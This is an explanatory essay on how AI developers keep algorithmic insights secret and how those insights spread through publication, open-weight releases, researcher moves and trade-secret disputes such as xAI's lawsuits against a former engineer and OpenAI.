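# Algorithmic secrecy and how AI research ideas spread between developers without hacking

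## What an AI developer can keep secret

Algorithmic secrecy, a common practice among AI companies, means withholding the techniques that make their systems better. The leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, build language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more of it, and that now write software and carry out long tasks. Building one takes computing power, data and knowledge of how to use them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights" and defines them as techniques, methods and pieces of design know-how that materially improve an AI system. The definition excludes chips, raw data, the finished model and anything the whole field already knows.

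Developers guard their insights, yet rivals often release similar systems within months. Espionage could explain some of this, but so could published papers, engineers who change jobs, or close study of a competitor's product. Sometimes two groups working from the same literature reach the same idea independently. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of what developers can hide, which depends on how they make a model.

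### How a language model is made

Most companies describe the process only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the institute's family of models, which was released with its data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The leading commercial models cost far more to train but go through the same broad sequence.

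Building a language model starts with an architecture, the plan of calculations that turns a text into a prediction. Today's language models use versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, in which each token (a word or fragment of a word) can draw information from other tokens in the text. The basic design is public, but a developer can hide its own changes to it, such as a way for tokens to exchange information with less computation, or a scheme that uses only part of the network for each token. Hiding these changes completely is difficult because outsiders can infer some of the design from a model's outputs and response times.

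A developer can also keep secret how it prepares its training data. The Olmo team cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens, removed duplicates, and selected a mix of about 6 trillion, repeating the better documents and including fewer of the rest. Companies disclose very little about these choices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 14 developers on what they make public, found data to be the most opaque area, as it had been in 2023 and 2024.

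During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in this text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. For the 32-billion-weight model this took about 45 days, first on 512 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) and then on 1,024. The potential secrets are mostly settings and engineering: how much to adjust the weights at each point in the run, how precisely to store the numbers, and how to split the work across the chips and recover when some fail. Two short stages followed, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, the other on long documents.

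A pretrained model continues text well but is not yet a good assistant. The Olmo team therefore trained it on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. In mathematics and programming, software can often grade the attempts. Reinforcement learning is central to reasoning models, which write out their intermediate working in a long "chain of thought" before they answer.

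The reinforcement learning stage is also hard to run efficiently. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Even after a good deal of optimisation, the chips that update the weights spent about three-quarters of their time idle, waiting for attempts to finish. A developer that knows how to choose the problems, score the attempts and keep the chips busy has something worth hiding, even if everybody knows it uses reinforcement learning.

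Deployment means running the model for customers. Developers may compress the weights, group many users' requests, or have a small model draft text for the large one to check. They also build software around the model that lets it search or use tools. Customers can see the model's speed and price, but they have to guess which methods the developer used.

### Four kinds of secret

A developer's private knowledge can be an idea, a recipe, a skill or a file of weights. People who argue about AI secrets often don't distinguish between these, although they spread in very different ways.

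An idea may fit in a sentence or a few lines of code. For example, anyone who hears "reward the model for solving problems that a program can mark" has learned the idea. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an insight as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets tokens draw on one another, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer cannot assume that its best ideas will be easy to protect. They estimate that an idea can stay useful for anywhere from weeks to years. The advantage ends when somebody else finds the idea or a better one replaces it.

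A full recipe is much bigger. It contains the settings of the final run, the exact data mix, the code, the order of the stages and, if the developer kept good records, the failed experiments. Experimentation is most of the work. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3, excluding the generation of artificial training data, and 82.2% of them went to trial runs, comparisons and failures. At the two dollars per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume in their own cost estimate, that is roughly $13.7 million for experimentation and $3 million for final training.

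Olmo 3 is a research project and might be unrepresentative, but Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate from financial disclosures that final runs take only 10–23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies. A rival with the complete record could skip much of the search, but not all of it, because settings that suit one set of data and one cluster of chips may need retuning on another. For the same reason, a recipe probably becomes outdated faster than the ideas in it. Moving a recipe usually means moving files, because a training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for anyone to memorize.

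Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but that their papers and code do not fully record. An experienced engineer may recognise which fluctuations in a training run signal a problem, or sense which of twenty plausible experiments is the best use of limited chips. Such knowledge spreads slowly, as people change employers or work side by side. If a team holds it collectively, a member who leaves takes only part of it. It can last through several generations of models if the people who have it keep practising.

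The weights are the product itself, stored as a very long list of numbers. At two bytes per number, the weights of the larger Olmo 3 model take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A copy works exactly as well as the original for anyone with enough chips to run it, and stays useful until better models make it obsolete. But the weights do not contain the recipe for making the model. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and still not learn what data went into it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains later. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training models on people's preferences between answers. Somebody who obtained the method before it was published would not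 have gained a model, but could have used it to make each of their own models more useful.

### What a technique is worth in compute

Researchers usually express the value of a technique in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP. A technique's compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. For example, a developer that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a technique worth 3x will match a rival that uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without it.

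*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain exactly and calls it "compute-equivalent gain". If A is the old method and A′ is the new one, the gain is a function f(C) such that training with A′ on compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with A on compute C. In the example, C is 3 × 10²⁶ and f(C) is 3.

They express the gain as a function instead of a single number because it can depend on the size of the run. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with compute. A technique that gives a 3x gain to a company with a very large cluster may therefore give less to a small laboratory that hears about it. The gains from separate techniques also can't just be multiplied together. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7x gain for one set of improvements, but the combined gain was 7.9x.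 A list of a rival's techniques with a multiplier for each will therefore tend to overstate what someone would gain by learning all of them.

The same measure works for improvements that come after pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) compares a model that has the improvement with a larger model that lacks it. If the two perform equally well, the gain is the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's.

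Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", his term for techniques that achieve the same results with less compute. He wrote that most are small, around 1.2x, while some are around 2x and one occasionally reaches about 10x.

### Which kind matters most

Amodei also made the best-known remark on the subject. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* on 10 March 2025, he listed help against industrial espionage among the things he wanted from the US government. He said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that people trying to steal them might be succeeding. He did not explain the figure, but a technique that makes training three times as efficient could account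 for it, since a $50 million training run would then do the work of a $150 million one.

On 6 August 2025 John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, brought up the remark on his podcast, Cheeky Pint, and asked how anyone keeps a commercial lead under such conditions. Amodei agreed that some secrets are like that, but he thought the field, as it matured, was becoming more about "know-how and ability to build complex objects". He said simple changes to the transformer "tend to be independently discovered" or soon become common knowledge. He thought a company could better defend work that is hard to engineer, or just tedious, because that knowledge is held collectively and leaks less easily.

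The two statements are compatible, and Amodei never said that engineering is the only real secret. But his emphasis suited his audience each time. A request for protection from spies is more persuasive if the secrets are tiny, and the head of a company has good reason to describe its lead as durable when discussing business. He offered no evidence on either occasion. He had, however, made the point about engineering before the podcast, in his January essay, where he described the innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model as mostly a matter of engineering efficiency.

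Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry more about the compact insights, and they agree with Amodei that small things leak more easily than large ones. They disagree with him about how long a small idea would have stayed exclusive without a leak. A leak shortens its owner's lead by three months if rivals would have found the idea in that time anyway, but if they would have needed three years, a few lines of code could be the developer's most valuable asset.

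According to the Olmo 3 accounts, most of the computing effort goes into finding a recipe that works, which gives some support to Amodei's later emphasis. But effort is a poor guide to value, since one good idea can make many experiments unnecessary. The value of a secret also depends on who learns it. A rival with plenty of chips and experienced engineers may need only the idea, because it can work out its own recipe, while a newcomer without those resources gains very little from the idea alone.

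### Where theft ends

Breaking into a network, copying files without permission and bribing an employee are plainly theft or something close to it. Reading a rival's paper, hiring its former staff, examining its products and having the same idea independently are, in themselves, ordinary competition. American law makes a similar distinction. It protects information as a trade secret if the information is valuable, not generally known and reasonably guarded. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation.

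The cases between these two are disputed, and many involve broken promises. An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement and tells a new employer what data mix her former employer used has breached the agreement without hacking anything. If she only steers her new colleagues away from an experiment she remembers failing, it is much harder to say whether she is using a secret or her own experience, and harder still for her former employer to prove that anything happened. Employees can also reveal secrets carelessly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat casual conversations and conference presentations as major risks, although the employee may mean no harm and the listener may have done nothing wrong.

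The other common dispute is about terms of service, the conditions that customers accept when they use a model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. A company that pays for access and then trains its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation, has probably broken that contract. It is much less clear whether the company has also taken a trade secret, because the developer sold it the answers. The claim of theft is stronger if the company opened its accounts under false names, since the 2016 Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means.

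## Publication and open models

For most of the field's history, nobody had to steal or guess a rival's ideas, because the inventors published them. Different kinds of publication give rivals different things. An announcement shows that something can be done. A paper explains the idea and gives evidence that it works, and code settles details that the paper leaves vague. Released weights let outsiders run the finished model and train it further. Replication means that an outside group has made the method work for itself, and adoption at scale means that people are building products on it.

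### The transformer, from paper to product

Google researchers posted the transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, in June 2017. It was about machine translation. The leading translation systems of the time mostly read a sentence word by word and carried a running summary forward, so training was slow, because each step had to wait for the one before. The transformer removed the chain. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value the first token takes in. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the whole operation is

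softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one. This is mostly matrix multiplication, so a chip can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

Rivals needed very little beyond "Attention Is All You Need", the June 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, to build their own. The paper listed the training settings, and Google released code the same month. The larger model took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs, which a university group could afford. In 2018 a Harvard researcher put a working version online with line-by-line explanations. The original transformer had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which generated the translation. OpenAI's first GPT model, announced in June 2018, used only the decoder and was trained to predict the next token in books. That October, Google published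 BERT, a model for analysing text that used only the encoder.

Developers adopted the transformer quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Before late 2022, text-reading transformers like BERT made up about three-quarters of the downloads. ChatGPT, the product that put Google under real pressure, came out in November 2022, more than five years after the 2017 transformer paper.

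People in the industry now tell this story as a warning. The blog Roughly Daily quotes a researcher who calls the paper a classic cautionary example and doubts that anybody pays Google for its patents on the technology. But the paper described an efficient translation system. The discovery that a very large transformer, trained only to predict text, would learn to do many other things came later, and OpenAI did much of that work at its own expense. Google could not have deliberately kept the valuable part secret in 2017 because it did not yet know what that part was.

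### Mixture-of-experts layers

Between its attention steps a transformer applies a second kind of block, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. In an ordinary "dense" model every token passes through all of them. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. If x is the token's representation, Eᵢ(x) the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) the router's weight for that expert, the layer computes

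y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

summed over the chosen experts only. The model can therefore store a great deal without using all of it at every step. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any one token.

The general idea of mixture-of-experts dates from 1991. Google researchers published a version for large language models in January 2017 and applied it to transformers in 2020 and 2021. It was awkward to train because a router tends to favour a few experts, which then learn more and receive even more tokens, while the others go unused. The papers proposed remedies, such as a penalty for uneven use, but outsiders had few good models to examine until the French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open models, credits Mixtral and a smaller Mistral model with Europe's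 brief lead in open-model downloads.

DeepSeek then published a variant with many small experts and used it in its V3 model of December 2024, which has 256 selectable experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has 384. Moonshot describes the architecture in its report as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3. Because DeepSeek had already published the design, Moonshot could have learned it without a leak. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models also use experts.

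Unlike a paper, an open-we, release has to include the model's exact architecture, including the number of layers and experts and the rule for choosing among the experts, because nobody can run the weights without it. Downloaders can also observe which experts the router picks, but not how the developer kept training stable.

Longpre and colleagues found that the use of mixture-of-experts models on Hugging Face rose roughly sevenfold. This figure is weaker evidence of how developers learned the design than the sequence of papers and models, because downloads reflect how many people use a model, and a few popular releases could account for much of the increase.

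### What a paper leaves out

Even long technical reports give little detail about some parts of the work. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open models, or groups of models, against 24 requirements about pretraining. All 41 sets of documentation described the stages of training, and 37 gave the amount of data. Only three identified the subject areas the data came from, and only two met the requirement on the compute used in the final run. None adequately reported how far the training data overlapped with the tests used to judge the model.

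Developers that released a model's weights often disclosed little about its data. The 27 models with open weights but limited access to data and code averaged 5.19 out of 24, and the best of them scored 10. The lowest score among fully open projects such as Olmo was 14. A developer's reports can also become vaguer over time. Meta's paper on the first Llama model named its data sources and the proportion drawn from each. Its Llama 3.1 report described data processing well but gave no comparable list of sources.

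A report that gives GPU-hours without enough explanation can still score zero for compute. The 24 requirements also give no credit for describing architecture or reinforcement learning, so a company can score badly while explaining an important new method in full. DeepSeek is roughly in this position. Its reports are much more useful for designing a model than for assembling a dataset, so a rival who reads them gets ideas and some of the settings but still has to find its own data mix.

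### How GPT-3-like models spread

Ben Cottier, working for the think tank Rethink Priorities, made the most detailed early study of this process in 2022. He asked how other developers obtained models comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it was dense, predicted text and used at least 10²³ FLOP in training, about a third of GPT-3's total. He examined nine models closely, two of which looked to him like attempts that had fallen short: PanGu-α from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from the research collective EleutherAI.

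Until May 2022, developers mostly got a model like GPT-3 by doing their own incremental research on top of published work. Meta then gave approved researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a deliberate replica of GPT-3. The release came two years after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but the project took only 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published about four months after training ended. Most of the lag came before the project began, and it depended more on when a developer with enough chips decided to make and share a replica than on how hard GPT-3 was to understand.

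Cottier ranked access to compute as the largest obstacle and expertise in training large models as the second. He treated coming up with new algorithmic insights as a separate, smaller obstacle. Groups without much money depended on sponsors. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free computing, and French research agencies provided €3 million to train the open model BLOOM. Shared software also helped. OpenAI had kept GPT-3's training code private, but Meta, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all used Megatron-LM, a toolkit that the chipmaker Nvidia had published.

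He also estimated how much just knowing that GPT-3 had succeeded sped up rivals' work. His best guess for Google and DeepMind was six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. A DeepMind researcher told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3, but that it "did add an organizational push".

Cottier also estimated how early GPT-3 arrived. The average trend in training compute implied that a model of that size would arrive about 25 months later. A trend allowing for unusually large projects implied a gap of two months, and one researcher's impression was a year. Cottier weighted these at 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives 11 months. He put the 90% range at 5 to 17 months but said it should probably be wider, which is almost certainly right, since two of the three estimates fall outside it.

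The study is dated, and Cottier expected its conclusions to change for later models. GPT-3's level of compute is now modest. Olmo 3, a 32-billion-weight model paid for by a non-profit, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times as much as GPT-3. Someone who wants a model of GPT-3's ability can download a better one. Cottier's definition would also exclude many of today's leading open models, because they use mixture-of-experts layers, and it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. His ranking of compute first probably still holds for anyone trying to match the best models. Where insights should rank is less certain, because GPT-3's developer had publicly explained the main idea.

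### The retreat from openness

When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and kept the weights of GPT-3 private, but continued to document its work for a while. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) contrasts the large research paper on GPT-3 with the GPT-4 report of March 2023, in which OpenAI withheld the architecture and training compute, citing competition and safety. Later models are documented in scattered launch posts, product pages and system cards (documents about a model's tests and risks). OpenAI disclosed just as little about how it trained its first reasoning model, o1.

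Google also began to restrict publication. After ChatGPT appeared, its research chief Jeff Dean introduced a policy of turning discoveries into products before publishing them, according to a Washington Post story relayed in Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements*. In April 2025 the Financial Times, relying on seven current and former scientists, reported stricter rules at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main points: a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and a requirement that researchers persuade several colleagues that a paper deserves publication. One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers now. DeepMind said that it was updating its policies and remained committed to publishing, which does not contradict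 the scientists' account.

The industry's average transparency score also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta, which published no technical report for Llama 4, dropped from 60 to 31. The criteria changed between the two years, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that still ranks among the most transparent, provides clearer evidence of the decline. In 2024 it disclosed that its training took 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A year later it declined to give that figure, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

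Disclosure has also declined among developers of open models. Islam and Zaman, whose audit ran to late August 2026, compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's score held at 6 for its first three entries, then dropped to 5, 4 and 3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. But developers still publish a good deal, including much of the work on looped models. Mozilla also reported that in the summer of 2026 a major American laboratory returned to open weights, and the US government debated a ban but decided against it.

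### Open weights across borders

Chinese companies released the weights of many more models over the same period. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, and ByteDance and Tencent released eight or nine times as many as before. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published both weights and detailed reports for their main open models.

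Developers elsewhere have adopted these models quickly. Lambert and Brand tracked downloads, derivatives (new models made by adapting existing ones) and traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at which models researchers use in their papers. Ma (2026) reports a South Korean think tank's count in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*.

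| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of open models | February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | Lambert and Brand |
| Open-weight use in papers that rely on one model family | 2026 | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
| New models from South Korean accounts, by the model they adapt | January to August 2026 | 49.3% | Ma |

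The South Korean share was 1.2% in 2023. These measures have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Automated software inflates download counts, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Alibaba's claims are higher than outside counts. The company told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, while the Hugging Face report summarised in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) put the number at over 170,000 three months later.

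American companies adapt Chinese models too. Most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released between January and July 2026 were derived from Chinese models, according to Hugging Face data reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). That count includes compressed copies and versions converted for particular chips, which take far less work than further training. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found that researchers in both countries engage with Chinese open models at similar rates, but that American patents almost never mention them (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). They suspect that legal caution explains the omission, so patents probably understate how much American companies use these models.

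Open models often spread across borders without the methods used to make them. A team in Seoul that adapts Qwen can sell the result but learns little about how to build Qwen's successor from scratch.

### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Recruitment used to be the standard explanation for why companies published research. According to Semafor, technology companies spent a decade attracting academics with large salaries and a promise that they could continue to publish. If that promise still mattered a great deal, DeepMind's stricter publication rules should have cost it researchers. Data from the firm Zeki, reported by Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, seem to fit. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's researchers say the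 publication rules may have contributed to the decline.

Many of those who left in the latest 12 months evidently took jobs at secretive companies. Of those who left, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Meta now ranks last and OpenAI second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has scored every year. Staff who spoke to Nolan mentioned cash offers, poor morale and shares in companies about to go public. Freedom to publish may still sway some researchers.

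Credit matters most to a company that people don't yet take seriously. DeepSeek was little known abroad before its V3 and R1 reports, and Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* finds that the most popular papers on the site come largely from Chinese organisations. Meta released Llama when it was behind OpenAI, and OpenAI became more secretive as it moved ahead. Companies therefore tend to be more open when they are behind than when they lead. DeepSeek's falling disclosure score fits this pattern, although Alibaba has continued to release weights while leading the market for open models.

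Developers that release open models can benefit from other people's improvements. Jin and colleagues compared official open models with versions that other people had fine-tuned, or trained further for particular tasks. In every size class, the best outside versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. The original developer can study those versions for free. Fine-tuning requires the model's weights but not its original training data, which may help explain why companies so often release the weights and withhold the data.

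A company may also hope that its model becomes the standard that others build around. Alibaba takes this approach with Qwen, which it releases in many sizes, and it sells cloud computing on which customers can run the models. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. But such a position seems fragile, since in the same data Llama's share fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. Switching from one downloadable model to another is evidently easy, so a company that wants to stay the default has to keep releasing good models.

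Companies mostly defend secrecy as protection against rivals. In their responses to the transparency index, they cited trade secrets and reverse engineering as reasons for withholding details of compute and architecture. One wrote that FLOP figures and parameter counts "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if combined with its other disclosures. For training data, they cited the risk of poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful material for a model to learn from. Fear of copyright suits is probably another reason they don't disclose training data.

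Safety, the other reason OpenAI gave in 2023, explains less of what companies have done. A six-month embargo does little to reduce the danger of a method that people could misuse for years, but six months matters a lot commercially. OpenAI's release of the weights of its GPT-OSS models in 2025 is equally consistent with concern about the safety of its most capable systems and with a wish to protect its best products.

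Whether withholding papers protects a lead is harder to test. DeepMind lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 despite its embargo, and its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release dates. Engineers who spoke to Fortune (2026) blamed a failure to prioritize AI coding. The companies that overtook it were secretive too, and DeepMind might have fallen further behind if it had published everything at once.

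## Researchers who change employers

If a company stops publishing its research, the employees who know the results can still leave. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a researcher can usually join a direct competitor immediately after resigning. The law lets her use her experience in the new job but forbids her from sharing her old employer's secrets. In AI research the two are hard to separate, because much of an experienced researcher's value comes from remembering the results of her last team's experiments.

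### What a researcher may take

A researcher who changes employers may still use her general skills, such as designing experiments, writing training code, spotting a failing run and judging which ideas are likely to keep working in a bigger model. She may also use anything public. She may not take documents, code, weights or experiment logs, or share secrets she has memorised. A private data mix usually remains her old employer's secret even if she devised it herself.

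Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American states' laws, expensive research proving that a process will not work can qualify as a trade secret. A detailed record of failed training runs could therefore be one. A researcher who remembers those runs can probably still tell new colleagues which approach she would try first, but telling them her old team's results would be much riskier.

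Even a vague tip can save a lot of compute. Suppose a team has 20 plausible ways to keep a reinforcement learning run stable, only one of which works, and each test costs $100,000 (50,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour). If the team tests them one at a time in random order, it will need (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5 tests on average, which cost $1.05 million. A new colleague who knows which one works reduces this to a single confirming test and saves $950,000. If she knows only that ten of the 20 fail, the team has ten left to try and needs 5.5 tests on average, which saves $500,000. If she knows only that one of the 20 works, the search is no shorter, but the team won't give up before finding it.

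A company with plenty of chips might run all 20 tests at once. Knowing which method works would then save it 19 tests but very little time, whereas a smaller developer testing one method after another would save weeks. The example also assumes that a method that fails at one company will also fail at another. If the old team's test failed because of a bug or something peculiar to its data, the new team may reject the one method that would have worked.

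### Non-competes, confidentiality and garden leave

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California law makes almost all such agreements void. Some other states let a company argue "inevitable disclosure", the claim that a former employee in a similar job cannot help using what she knows. California also rejects this argument, as Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI*. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete.

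Confidentiality agreements remain enforceable in California, and a company can sue a former employee who breaks one. Suing the employee's new employer for taking a trade secret is harder. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the company must show that it had a trade secret, that the new employer misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened harm. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly or broke a duty of confidence. The Act does not let judges stop someone from taking a job. They can put conditions on the job, but only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

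British employers can delay an employee's move to a rival for longer. UK courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and area, according to Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*. Employers can also put an employee who has resigned on garden leave, which means she is paid until her notice period ends but does no work and cannot start another job during that time.

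Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has used paid non-competes to much the same effect. Former employees said that six-month agreements were common, including for some people who had worked on Google's Gemini models, and that senior researchers had year-long ones, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. The delay protects particular ideas better than it keeps a rival from gaining a good scientist, because a researcher's skill stays useful longer than most ideas do.

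Britain may restrict non-competes. The government announced a three-month limit in May 2023 but took no action, according to DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts*. In November 2025 a later government sought views on options ranging from a limit on length to a complete ban. The competition regulator called non-competes a "blunt" tool and suggested that confidentiality agreements and garden leave might do less harm, according to Withers' *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses*. If ministers banned only non-competes, DeepMind could presumably restore some of the delay by writing longer notice periods into its contracts.

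### xAI's lawsuits

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of xAI shares, resigned three days later, and then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets. xAI also said that he had uploaded its entire code base to a personal cloud account.

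Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* on 2 September 2025. It required Li to give up his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed the deletion. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

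xAI sued OpenAI itself that September over the departure of eight employees. It alleged that OpenAI had organised the moves to obtain its secrets, which OpenAI denied. Judge Lin dismissed the claim on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. As Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports, the evidence against the individuals varied a great deal. Two had allegedly copied files while discussing jobs with the same OpenAI recruiter over an encrypted messaging app. Another had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI, and xAI did not allege that two others had taken anything at all. The judge thought xAI might have a case against a couple of the employees, but it had not described any wrongdoing by OpenAI. Tishler points out that the restraining order had also weakened xAI's position. Because Li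 never started work at OpenAI, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used what he took.

xAI's revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said his slides covered its training recipes, the problems it had met in training after the pretraining stage, and which methods had given the best results. The first page bore the words "confidential material". On 15 June 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she wrote that asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not by itself encourage them to reveal secrets. xAI had not filed the slides with the court, so she could not tell how detailed they were. The interviewers might never have seen the label, or might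 have thought it referred to Li's promise to keep his job application private.

She also held that OpenAI would not have been liable even if its engineers had recognised a secret, because xAI alleged only that they had heard it. She read the Act to mean that a company acquires a secret by doing something to get it, not by passively receiving it. Under that reading, employers can ask an engineer from a rival to describe a technical project in a job interview, provided that they don't ask for secrets and don't knowingly use any that come up. But other judges don't have to follow a trial court's decision, and Judge Lin did not rule on whether the results of xAI's training experiments were trade secrets.

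### Proving that a rival used a secret

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to find traces of its methods inside OpenAI's models. A company can detect the theft of its customer list when a competitor starts calling the customers, but outsiders can rarely tell which code or experiments went into a language model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* suggests looking at how quickly the rival developed the technology. In *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a former chief executive's new company demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a colleague had left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The new company had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.

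Speed is weaker evidence in language modelling, where several companies may release similar improvements within weeks of one another. A company that sues also has to show that its information was secret. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court overturned a $40 million verdict in a case between two manufacturers because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant had to prove the claimed secrets could be discovered lawfully. The decision should help AI companies that say they found a technique in the public literature.

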